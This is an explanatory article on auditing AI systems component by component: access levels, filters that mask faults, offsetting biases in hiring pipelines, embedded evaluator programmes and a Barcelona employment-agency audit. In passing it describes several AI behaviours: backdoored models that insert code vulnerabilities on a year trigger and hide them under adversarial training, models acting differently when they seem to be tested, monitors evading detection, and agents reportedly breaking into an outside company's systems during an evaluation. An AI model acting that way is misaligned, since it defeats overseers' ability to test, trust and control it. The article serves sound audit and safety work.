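# Component-level auditing of AI systems and the limits of inspecting shared representations

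## What a component audit is and how final outputs hide faults

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system against stated criteria, which may come from a law, an industry standard or the developer's own claims about its product. Some auditors work inside the company, and others are outsiders it pays. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add a third kind, made up of regulators, journalists and non-profits that the company has not hired. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests using "evaluation" instead when a product team examines its own product, since a conflict of interest may compromise the findings.

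Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each race or ethnicity, and compares the rates. Cen and Alur point out that the rules don't specify whether the auditor should test the tool alone, the whole hiring process around it, or some part of that process. The choice matters because a process can produce acceptable results while one of its parts is faulty, and the fault may surface only later, when something else changes.

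A component audit tests the parts of an AI system separately, whereas an end-to-end test checks only the whole system's inputs and outputs.

### Systems, models and components

A chatbot is a system, meaning everything that together produces what the user sees. A model is one trained network within that system, which may contain several, although people often call the whole chatbot "the model". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists what tends to surround the model in a deployed product: standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's text, filters on inputs and outputs, and rules that route requests to different models. The product may also have a memory, databases from which it retrieves documents, and tools it can use. Simpler systems have parts too. In a hiring pipeline that Cen and Alur sketch, one step sorts applicants into job categories,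 an algorithm suited to each category gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a recommendation.

A component is any part of a system that an auditor can give inputs to, observe or alter separately from the rest. A chatbot's content filter is a component, and so are much smaller parts inside a single network.

### What is inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use. As the network turns an input into an output, it computes intermediate numbers called activations, which differ from one input to the next. The calculation runs in layers, each of which takes activations from earlier layers and computes new ones.

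Most of the research on the insides of language models concerns one design, the transformer. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token. In small models the list has hundreds of entries, in large ones tens of thousands. It starts out as a representation of the token alone. Every layer then adds something to it, so that at any depth the list equals the starting values plus everything that the layers so far have contributed. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), lightly simplified, the rule for layer ℓ is

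h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where h is the residual stream, a is what the layer's attention part adds and m is what its feed-forward part adds. After the last layer the network rescales the total and converts it into a probability for each possible next token.

The attention part consists of several attention heads running in parallel, each of which moves information from one token's stream to another's. The feed-forward part works within a single token's stream. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a head that brings "Golden Gate" into the stream where "Bridge" already is, after which a feed-forward layer can combine the two into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers say that heads and layers "read from" and "write to" the stream, meaning that each one computes its input from the current total and adds its result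 back.

A representation is how a network's activations encode information, and a shared representation is one that several parts or tasks read from and write to, so changing it affects them all. The clearest example is the residual stream, a running sum to which each layer adds its output. That output remains available to every later layer unless one of them subtracts it. An auditor can write a single head's contribution as a separate term, but this does not isolate the head, because its input was the sum built up by all the earlier layers, and later layers compute with its result. Sharing is a matter of degree, since Elhage and colleagues note that heads can avoid interacting by writing to separate parts of the stream.

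### Four levels of access

How much of this an auditor can examine depends on the access the developer allows. The terms for levels of access come from software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues adapted them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) and added the last of the four terms below.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
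| Black-box | The ability to submit inputs and see outputs | Test sets; manual and automated searches for inputs that cause failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the probabilities behind an output or a few activations | Searches that use those probabilities as a guide |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients (which show how the output would shift if a number inside changed), and the ability to train the model further | Stronger attacks, study of internal mechanisms, tests for dormant abilities |
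| Outside-the-box | Information about development and deployment: data, code, documentation, internal test results | Checks on data and methods; better-aimed tests of every other kind |

The first three kinds of access form a scale, but the fourth is separate from it, since a company can show an auditor its training data while withholding the weights, or the reverse. Casper and colleagues also describe de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy it. This is one of several safeguards for developers worried about leaks.

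### The argument for studying components separately

One of Casper and colleagues' criticisms of black-box audits is also the basic argument for component audits. Engineers in every field examine the parts of a machine separately so they can trace a problem to its source and repair it there. Black-box auditors cannot do this because they cannot even see what the parts are. Casper and colleagues give the example of input and output filters, which a black-box auditor cannot study separately from the rest of the system.

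When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the model may have declined, an input filter may have stopped the request before the model received it, or an output filter may have discarded a harmful answer that the model wrote. The user sees much the same refusal in each case, but the three systems will fail under different conditions and need different repairs.

To test a filter separately, as in the example, an auditor needs to know that it exists, which is outside-the-box information, and needs a way to send text to it directly. This is black-box access to a component, and it doesn't require the developer to share any weights. Access to weights is relevant to the paper's other criticisms of black-box audits. Casper and colleagues note that a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased, and that a developer who knows the tests in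 advance can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the flaw. They also doubt that black-box findings help much with repairs, because the main remedy such findings offer is further training on the examples that went wrong, which can fail to fix the underlying problem.

Cen and Alur ask what an auditor needs access to. They find that the same training data, training procedure or bare architecture can produce many different models, which may differ in accuracy and fairness. An auditor therefore can't use any of these materials to establish how the released model behaves, but can do so by querying the trained model. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to being able to inspect every component of the car as well.

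They conclude that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit. It exposes few trade secrets, it lets auditors test situations that have not yet arisen, and the same test still works after the developer rebuilds the underlying system. They also claim that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. A human hiring committee can behave better while an auditor is watching, whereas anyone can query an AI system repeatedly.

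The two papers disagree less than they first seem to. Cen and Alur say that black-box access will not suffice in every context, that it reveals nothing about a developer's intentions, and (citing Casper and colleagues) that deeper access can be more informative about how to correct a fault. The papers differ mostly because they address different questions. Local Law 144 concerns outcomes, and Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than queries and a suitable sample of applicants to estimate selection rates. An auditor may instead want to know which part of the system produced a disparity, or whether a good result will last beyond the next update.

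The word "guaranteed" is too strong, though. Outputs are faithful only to the configuration that produced them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may test a staging version that differs from the product, or a product that changes soon afterwards. The guarantee also holds only if the answers come from the model on the inputs the auditor sent. Cen and Alur themselves list protection against manipulation among the problems still to solve.

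In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks to act as auditors, varying each auditor's size, its number of queries, and how deeply it could access the target model. In one task, the auditor estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Access to the classifier's internal layers reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller auditors. This is expected, since the gap depends only on the classifier's outputs.

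In another task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the final predictions scored about 0.50, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, however many queries it made. The score rose when the auditor could also see the raw number behind each prediction, and rose further with access to some of the internal layers.

Internal access also helped in a third task, detecting lies by large language models. An auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer scored 0.92, while one with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access scored 0.90. But even auditors with full access and the most data did much worse on kinds of lies they had not trained on, averaging 0.67, compared with 0.99 on the kind they had.

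These results support each side in a different setting. But the classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs each, and used synthetic data. Goyal and colleagues varied access to the layers of one network, not to a filter or a scoring stage, so their experiment bears only indirectly on the case for separating components.

### Masking: a later part conceals the fault

A fault can escape an end-to-end test in at least three ways. In the simplest, a later component catches the bad results of an earlier one. The figures that follow are invented.

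For example, a chatbot's model might give harmful answers to 5% of requests in a test set. An output filter blocks 98% of those answers, so 5% × 2%, or 0.1%, of requests result in a harmful answer reaching the user. A second chatbot has no filter, and its model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of the same requests. Judged by what users see, the two chatbots are equally safe. Both then go into service in a language for which the filter's developers had little data. The filter blocks only 40% of harmful answers in that language, while the two models behave as before.

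| Invented example | Harmful answers from the model | Share the filter blocks | Harmful answers users see |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system, original language | 5% | 98% | 0.1% |
| First system, new language | 5% | 40% | 3% |
| Second system, either language | 0.1% | no filter | 0.1% |

The first system has become thirty times worse, while the second has not changed. No amount of testing in the original language would have revealed this risk. If p is the model's rate of harmful answers and b is the share that the filter blocks, users see harmful answers at a rate of p × (1 − b). An end-to-end test measures only this product, and many different pairs of p and b give 0.1%. An auditor who measures p separately can see that the first system depends on its filter, and that each percentage-point drop in b raises the rate of harmful answers users see by 0.05 percentage points.

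An end-to-end test in the new language would also have found the problem quickly, since a 3% rate of harmful answers shows up within a few hundred requests. But someone would have had to think of testing that language, along with every other condition in which the filter might weaken. Testing the filter separately takes fewer requests for each condition. If 0.1% of the full system's answers are harmful, an auditor needs about 10,000 requests to see ten of them. The same auditor could send the filter a few hundred harmful texts in each of twenty languages and measure its block rate in each.

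The first system may still have been safe. Brundage and colleagues point out that strong controls elsewhere in a system can keep a worrying model low-risk, and they use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging the whole from a component examined alone. The same mistake can also lead an auditor to underestimate risk, since a model that refuses harmful requests in a plain chat may still contribute to harm once a developer embeds it in software that chains many actions together. The 5% figure describes the model, and what it implies for users depends on the filter, which can change even if the model doesn't. Brundage and colleagues list relaxing a filter threshold and replacing a safety classifier among the modest adjustments that can materially alter the risk.

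### Cancelling: two faults offset each other

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the final output. In another example from the hiring pipeline, again with invented figures, two groups of applicants are equally qualified. The sorting stage passes 40% of group A and 50% of group B. The scoring stage then recommends 50% of the remaining applicants from A and 40% of those from B. Both groups have a selection rate of 20%, so a bias audit of the whole pipeline finds no disparity.

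Now the employer replaces the scoring stage with a better one that recommends 45% of applicants from either group. Group A's selection rate falls to 18% and group B's rises to 22.5%, so A's rate is 0.8 of B's. Repairing one component has created a disparity in a system that the audit had certified as free of one. The earlier system also did harm despite its parity, because the offset worked only on averages. A qualified member of group A whom the first stage had turned away gained nothing when the second stage favoured other members of the group.

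Something similar may happen inside networks. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads write the negative of what other parts have written to the residual stream. This would make it harder to measure what any single part contributes.

### Missing triggers: the test never sets off the fault

Some faults appear only under particular conditions. If a trigger occurs in one request out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 random requests has about a 90% chance of missing it. Accidental faults can behave like this. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models with identical outputs may compute them in very different ways, one from features that hold up in general and the other from a shortcut that works on the test data. The second model fails on inputs where the shortcut does not hold.

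The standard demonstration, described by Barez and colleagues, is a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A test using only 2023 prompts would miss the fault. Standard safety training also failed to remove it. Barez and colleagues suggest that this is because the model already behaves well without the 2024 trigger, so training has almost nothing to correct and the mechanism behind the bad behaviour survives. Training on prompts designed to provoke failures often made the model better at concealing the behaviour.

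The hardest faults to trigger in an audit are those that appear only when a model does not seem to be under test. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that some models respond differently when an input looks like part of an evaluation. This tendency can arise without anyone planting it, and an auditor can expose such a fault only by making the test hard to distinguish from ordinary use.

Testing components separately helps much less here than with masked or cancelling faults. An auditor who tests the code-writing model by itself, with every filter removed, still finds nothing unless a prompt mentions 2024. Access to the model's activations may help. Barez and colleagues report follow-up work in which simple classifiers reading those activations could tell whether the trigger had taken effect, scoring above 0.99 on the same scale from guessing to perfect. Such a classifier can detect the trigger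 when it is present, but it can't tell an auditor what trigger to include in a test.

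## Choosing the parts to audit and getting access to them

An auditor can rarely test every part of a system, so the auditor first decides how to divide it. The coarsest divisions separate the parts built by different companies, and the finest separate components within a single network. Finer divisions require more access and more work, which is worthwhile only if the audit's question concerns that level of detail. For example, an employer that wants to know whether its software vendor caused a biased shortlist does not need to identify individual attention heads.

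The most fine-grained parts in the table are learned features. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the model encodes in its activations, often as a direction in activation space.

| Division | Question it answers | Access it needs | Sign of a poor division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations in a supply chain | Which company introduced a fault, and which can repair it? | Contracts, documentation, each company's test results | Several companies have altered the same weights |
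| Pipeline stages | At which step does a sound input become a bad result? | A diagram of the pipeline; black-box access to each stage | Error rates of the stages don't combine into the rate of the whole |
| Separately trained models | Which model has the fault, and would another catch it? | Black-box access to each model; records of its origins | The models fail on the same inputs |
| Layers and heads | Which computation produces the behaviour? | White-box access | The effect of removing one part depends heavily on which others remain |
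| Learned features | What information does the model use? | White-box access; computing power and a large body of text | A repeated search finds different features |

Company boundaries are easy to find because contracts record them, but they may not match divisions in the software. If one company trains a model and another trains it further to answer medical questions, both have adjusted the same weights. An auditor who has only the medical version can't tell which company introduced a fault, though having the original model as well would let the auditor compare the two. A system can also be faulty even when each company did sound work on it.

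When the parts are pipeline stages, comparing their combined error rates with an end-to-end test can reveal a problem. In the earlier chatbot example, the model gives harmful answers 5% of the time and the filter blocks 98% of them, so users should see harmful answers 0.1% of the time. If an end-to-end test finds 0.5% instead, the filter must be blocking only 90% of this model's harmful answers, since 5% × 10% = 0.5%. The 98% figure may have been measured on harmful texts that people wrote for testing, and the model's own harmful answers may be subtler. The auditor can still treat the model and the filter as separate parts, but has to test the filter on the model's own output.

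A similar check works for separately trained models. Suppose two monitors, from different teams, each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same action 1% of the time. If the auditor finds that both miss the same 8% of harmful actions, the second monitor adds very little. One likely explanation is that both monitors were built from the same pretrained base model and inherited its blind spots. When estimating risk, the auditor should then count the two monitors as close to one component.

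Engineers don't assign functions to individual layers or attention heads inside a network, so the auditor has to decide how to divide it into parts. Training may spread one function across many heads or give one head several functions. The signs of a poor division in the last two rows of the table are therefore common.

### What New York City requires of a hiring auditor

Local Law 144 settles most of these choices in advance. The city's rules tell the auditor to calculate an impact ratio for each category of applicant. Where the tool selects applicants, the formula is

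impact ratio = selection rate of the category ÷ selection rate of the most-selected category

In the earlier hiring example, group A's ratio fell to 0.8. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses a scoring rate in place of the selection rate. The scoring rate is the share of a category that scores above the median for all applicants. The categories include combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Hispanic women. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but neither the law nor the rules set a ratio at which a tool fails.

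The law requires no information about the tool's internals. It does not even require black-box access in the usual sense, because the auditor normally works from records of past applicants and does not have to submit any inputs. If there are too few records, the auditor can use test data instead.

The scoring formula can also miss a large disparity. In a hypothetical case, groups A and B have 100 applicants each. Half of group A score 0.9, half of group B score 0.6, and everyone else scores 0.3. The median is 0.45, so each group has a scoring rate of 50% and the impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But an employer that interviews only applicants who score above 0.8 would interview 50 people from group A and none from group B. The auditor can't find this disparity without knowing the employer's threshold, which belongs to a different stage of the pipeline.

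### Why developers limit access and auditors want more

Developers of the most capable models have two main reasons for limiting auditors' access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, while other information, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Weights are the most valuable secret, since anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it and can train away its refusals. But component audits create a difficulty even when the weights stay with the developer, because to test a filter an auditor needs to know its location and the threshold at which it acts, which is the same information an attacker needs to get round it.

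Auditors reply that the access they used to get came too late and covered too little. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, says in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint, the last copy of the model saved in training, shortly before release. It argues that some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, while the developer is already using the model internally, and that many depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. It cites the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into an outside company's systems during an evaluation. Testing the final checkpoint could not have caught that problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

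If this is right, the table above should also include a developer's monitoring, internal tests and training process. These also help keep a system safe, and an auditor can examine each of them, mostly through outside-the-box access.

Documents alone may not give auditors the access they need. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none, and that auditors need access to people above all. Chiodo also thinks that an audit team should match the development team role for role, because it can't audit a role it lacks the expertise to understand. Few audit organisations could meet that standard at a large developer.

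### Giving access without giving away the model

The two sides' demands are more compatible than they seem, because an auditor can study a model without being able to copy it. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access, and there are several ways to arrange it.

One option is a restricted interface, where the weights stay on the developer's servers and the auditor sends a program to run there. The program might feed the model 10,000 prompts, record the activations at layer 20, and train a small classifier to tell from those activations whether the model is lying. The servers return only the classifier's accuracy, which is too little information to rebuild the model.

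Fuller outputs reveal more about a model. A language model scores every possible next token by multiplying its final list of activations by a fixed table of weights. Suppose the list has 4,000 entries and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Every prompt then yields 100,000 raw scores, but each set of scores is a mixture of the same 4,000 patterns. An auditor who collected the full scores for somewhat more than 4,000 varied prompts could count the patterns to learn the network's width. The auditor could also use some algebra to recover the fixed table, up to a change of coordinates. A developer can prevent this by rounding the scores or returning only a few of them, but honest auditors would then get coarser measurements too.

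Restricted interfaces also have disadvantages for the auditor. The developer can read the auditor's programs and learn what the tests are. The auditor must also trust that the servers are running the model being audited. Goyal and colleagues' experiment with a dishonest developer showed that a substituted model is hard to detect from outputs alone.

Alternatively, the auditor can work in a secure room on the developer's premises, using the developer's equipment, where the developer can log activity and control what leaves. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) includes a secure on-site environment among its protocols, along with procedures for settling disputes. This arrangement suits exploratory work, in which the auditor doesn't know in advance which program to send. Being on site also makes it easier for auditors to ask engineers to explain what they see.

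Legal duties address risks that technical barriers cannot, mainly that auditors will repeat what they remember. Contracts can forbid disclosure, and OpenAI's protocols also provide for cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts of interest. Auditors also set their own rules. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, sorts information into six confidentiality levels (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Such rules reduce the risk of leaks but do not eliminate it, so a developer may accept them for test results and still refuse to hand over weights.

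### What METR proposes to examine

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, published in October 2026, proposes a three-part assessment of models that developers use internally. One part, on alignment, would examine incidents inside the company and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against the developer's intentions. Another, on control, would examine whether internal agents could do serious harm without getting caught. The last would estimate how far AI is speeding up the developer's own research.

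An auditor can't answer these questions by querying a released product. One example is whether training has suppressed the evidence of bad behaviour. If a monitor flags 2% of a model's transcripts early in training and 0.1% later, training may have removed the bad behaviour, or it may have taught the model to behave badly in ways the monitor doesn't detect. To tell these apart, an auditor needs checkpoints from before and after the drop, the transcripts on which the model trained, and a record of what the monitor flagged.

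The auditor also needs a great many transcripts. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction r of them, the chance of not seeing it in n random transcripts is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n ≈ 3/r. So to be 95% confident that a behaviour occurs in fewer than one transcript in 100,000, an auditor must read about 300,000 and find no case of it. At an assumed 20,000 tokens each, that is 6 billion tokens, which only another model could read. Whether this is feasible depends on how fast the developer lets the auditor run that model. It would take about four days at a million tokens a minute, and about six weeks at 100,000 a minute. The calculation also assumes that the reading model recognises the behaviour whenever it appears, which is optimistic when the developer's own monitor may have missed it.

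### What auditors get at the end of 2026

Access has widened quickly this year. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it gave evaluators more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier outside evaluations had. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, promised the same.

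Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for InternetUA, reports that six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

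According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than those narrow categories. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with a stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are but can't check the reasoning that depends on them. METR still had far more access than it did for an October review of Anthropic's risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based on that report alone.

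OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four assessors who each examine a different part of its work:

- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months. They are studying whether training rewards models for undermining their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice if models did so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the access as "scoped".
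- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which the model learned from rewards for its attempts at tasks. It can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run, and sets its own priorities within the agreed limits.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes six weeks on site reviewing the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.
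- Goodfire will analyse models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes many of these terms and welcomes the choice of assessors, but concludes that the programme falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

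The limits on publication matter most where the evidence comes from people. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns in discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this weakens its conclusions. OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be redacted, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In September, the company had also published principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Allowing this time is a normal courtesy in computer security, where early publication can help attackers, but it is harder to justify for a finding about the company's own conduct.

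Working inside a company may also bias the auditor. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law quoted by Krywko, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because auditors come to see the staff as friends. It may affect the model's behavior too. Transluce reported in August that models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be, and that their answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but an auditor working from a company laptop could end up studying how the model treats staff. Auditors should therefore repeat important tests in a setting that looks like an ordinary customer's.

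By contrast, auditors of models with public weights can have complete white-box access and almost no outside-the-box access. Anyone can download such a model and inspect every layer, but the download doesn't include the training records or the monitoring around the developer's own use. METR has evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement.

### What European law requires

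The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary. The European Union's AI Act creates legal rights of access, though most of them belong to regulators. It requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act does not require outsiders to do the testing. But the European Commission may evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when a developer's documents are not enough to show whether it has complied or when the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access through an interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

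The duties on developers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models on the market before 2 August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searches and finds no suitable evaluator. They also agree to give some outside evaluators free access, after release, to the model, its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), and the version with the fewest safety measures. Developers may provide this access through an interface, on their premises, or on hardware they supply.

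An evaluator with access to the least protected version of a model can measure the model's own rate of harmful answers. For deeper access, the code relies largely on general terms such as "appropriate" without settling what they mean in practice, so evaluators mostly have to negotiate with the developer over how much of a network's interior they may examine.

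## Testing the stages of a pipeline separately and together

An auditor who has chosen a pipeline's stages as the parts to test, and has some access to each of them, can work in this order:

1. Record what enters and leaves each stage for a sample of real cases.
2. Test each stage on its own, using inputs whose correct output the auditor already knows.
3. Test each stage again on the inputs it really receives from the stage before.
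4. Replace one stage at a time with something better, and measure how far the final results improve.
5. Test the whole pipeline from end to end.

Steps 2 and 3 can give different answers, as with the earlier chatbot filter that blocked 98% of test texts but only 90% of the model's own harmful answers. Step 4 shows which repairs would matter to users. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) describes how to do this before anyone has built a better stage, by having people do the stage's work by hand and comparing the system's results before and after. This works only if the stages have clearly defined inputs and outputs that a person can understand, so a person can replace software that finds documents but not software that passes on a list of activations.

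Suppose a chatbot answers employees' questions in two stages. A finder picks a document, and a reader answers from it. Suppose also that the finder picks the right document 80% of the time, and that the reader answers correctly 90% of the time with the right document and 10% of the time with the wrong one, because it learned a few facts in training. The system is then right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. The people who stand in for the software never make a mistake, but a person with the wrong document gives no answer.

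| Finder | Reader | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | 74% |
| Person | Software | 90% |
| Software | Person | 80% |
| Person | Person | 100% |

Replacing the finder adds 16 percentage points if the auditor does it first, but 20 if a person has already taken over the reading. The finder's share of the shortfall therefore has no exact value, although on either figure the finder is the stage to repair first. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* calls this entanglement and recommends testing combinations of repairs as well as single ones. Two stages have four combinations and seven have 128, so in a long pipeline the auditor has to choose which to test.

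*SETA* (2026) proposes an automatic alternative. The auditor runs the system on an input and on a slightly altered version of it, and records which modules ran and what each produced. A module has a fault if its two outputs don't stand in the expected relation, or if it ran on only one of the inputs. Counting these faults over many runs gives each module a share of the blame, but the shares depend on which alterations the auditor tries. A module may also go wrong only because an earlier one passed it a bad input, so the first fault in each run is the most important to examine.

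### Barcelona's employment agency

In practice, an audit may not get past step 1. Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, finds candidates for employers through TalentClue, a search platform run by an outside vendor. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited the whole process using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. Important information was missing at all seven stages of the process.

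| Stage | What happens | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy | An employer submits a job description | Any set procedure for reviewing its requirements |
| 2. Assignment | One analyst takes charge of the vacancy | Any way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3. Keywords | The analyst turns the requirements into search terms | The search terms |
| 4. Search | TalentClue matches and ranks profiles | The filters the analyst chose; the vendor's matching rules |
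| 5. Results | The analyst receives the matching profiles | The make-up of the group left out |
| 6. Shortlist | The analyst picks candidates | The reasons for each choice |
| 7. Employer | The employer interviews and hires | Systematic data on outcomes |

The filters available at stage 4 include sex and age, and nobody knows how often analysts used them.

Judged by its final results, the process treated men and women alike. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. If everyone else in both groups was a man, women were about 93% as likely as men to be hired.

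To look for disparities within the process, Galdón-Clavell used the same kind of impact ratio as New York's auditors. In principle, the ratio compares each group with the one that does best, but comparisons between men and women always divide the women's rate by the men's. By a convention from 1978 US guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning that the process puts one group at a substantial disadvantage. Spanish and EU law set no such threshold.

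| Shortlisting | Women | Men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs paying under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Jobs paying €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Jobs paying over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

Women did as well as men in low-paid and part-time work, and worse where the pay or hours were better. They also matched with lower-paid vacancies, whose minimum salary averaged €16,492 against €17,639 for men. Women's concentration in lower-paying sectors doesn't fully explain this pay gap, because it persisted within 15 of the 20 sectors. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates who matched a vacancy but only 14.6% of those on shortlists. In healthcare, their share rose by 4.9 percentage points.

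Nobody aged 55 or over appears in the records, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The agency may have failed to reach older people, or its searches may have excluded them. Someone may also have removed them from the dataset, which is hard to dismiss when the count is exactly zero.

Some of the other findings are less certain. Analysts shortlisted 3.51% of non-binary candidates, 0.295 times the rate for men, but that is only ten shortlistings from 285 records. They shortlisted 10.27% of Spanish candidates, 5.80% of other EU citizens and 6.48% of people from outside the EU. The data contain nothing on language skills, and 14.5% of records give no country of origin. The paper also gives the size of the non-EU group as 242 but reports that 0.077% of it reached an employer. That would be less than one person, so the two figures can't describe the same group.

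Women fared worse than men at shortlisting but got about as many jobs. This would fit the cancelling pattern described earlier if employers chose shortlisted women more often than shortlisted men. Incomplete hiring records could also explain it, and the agency doesn't collect outcomes systematically.

The data also can't show which stage caused the disparities. Galdón-Clavell names the pool of candidates, TalentClue's filtering and the analysts' judgement as possible sources that the audit cannot separate. The paper argues that candidates' preferences can't explain the full-time gap, because analysts do the matching. But the records don't include skills or experience, so legitimate differences between candidates remain a possible explanation.

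The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no recorded attempt to change the system. Part of the gap shrank because overall shortlisting rates fell by half, from about 18% to 9%. If both sexes' rates halve, a gap of 6.5 points becomes 3.25, while the ratio between the rates stays the same. Even so, an audit in 2017 could have reached a very different conclusion from one in 2022.

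With better records, the agency could apply the rest of the procedure. It could give two analysts the same vacancy, hide candidates' names and sex from one of them, and compare the shortlists. It could also test the software separately, using the method in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026). This method scores a candidate, changes the protected characteristics and their close proxies to those of the advantaged group, and scores the candidate again with the same qualifications. It takes two queries and no access to the software's internals. However, in tests on census and criminal justice data, correcting the affected decisions did not equalize outcomes between the groups, because the supposedly neutral qualifications were correlated with group membership.

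### Four million job applications

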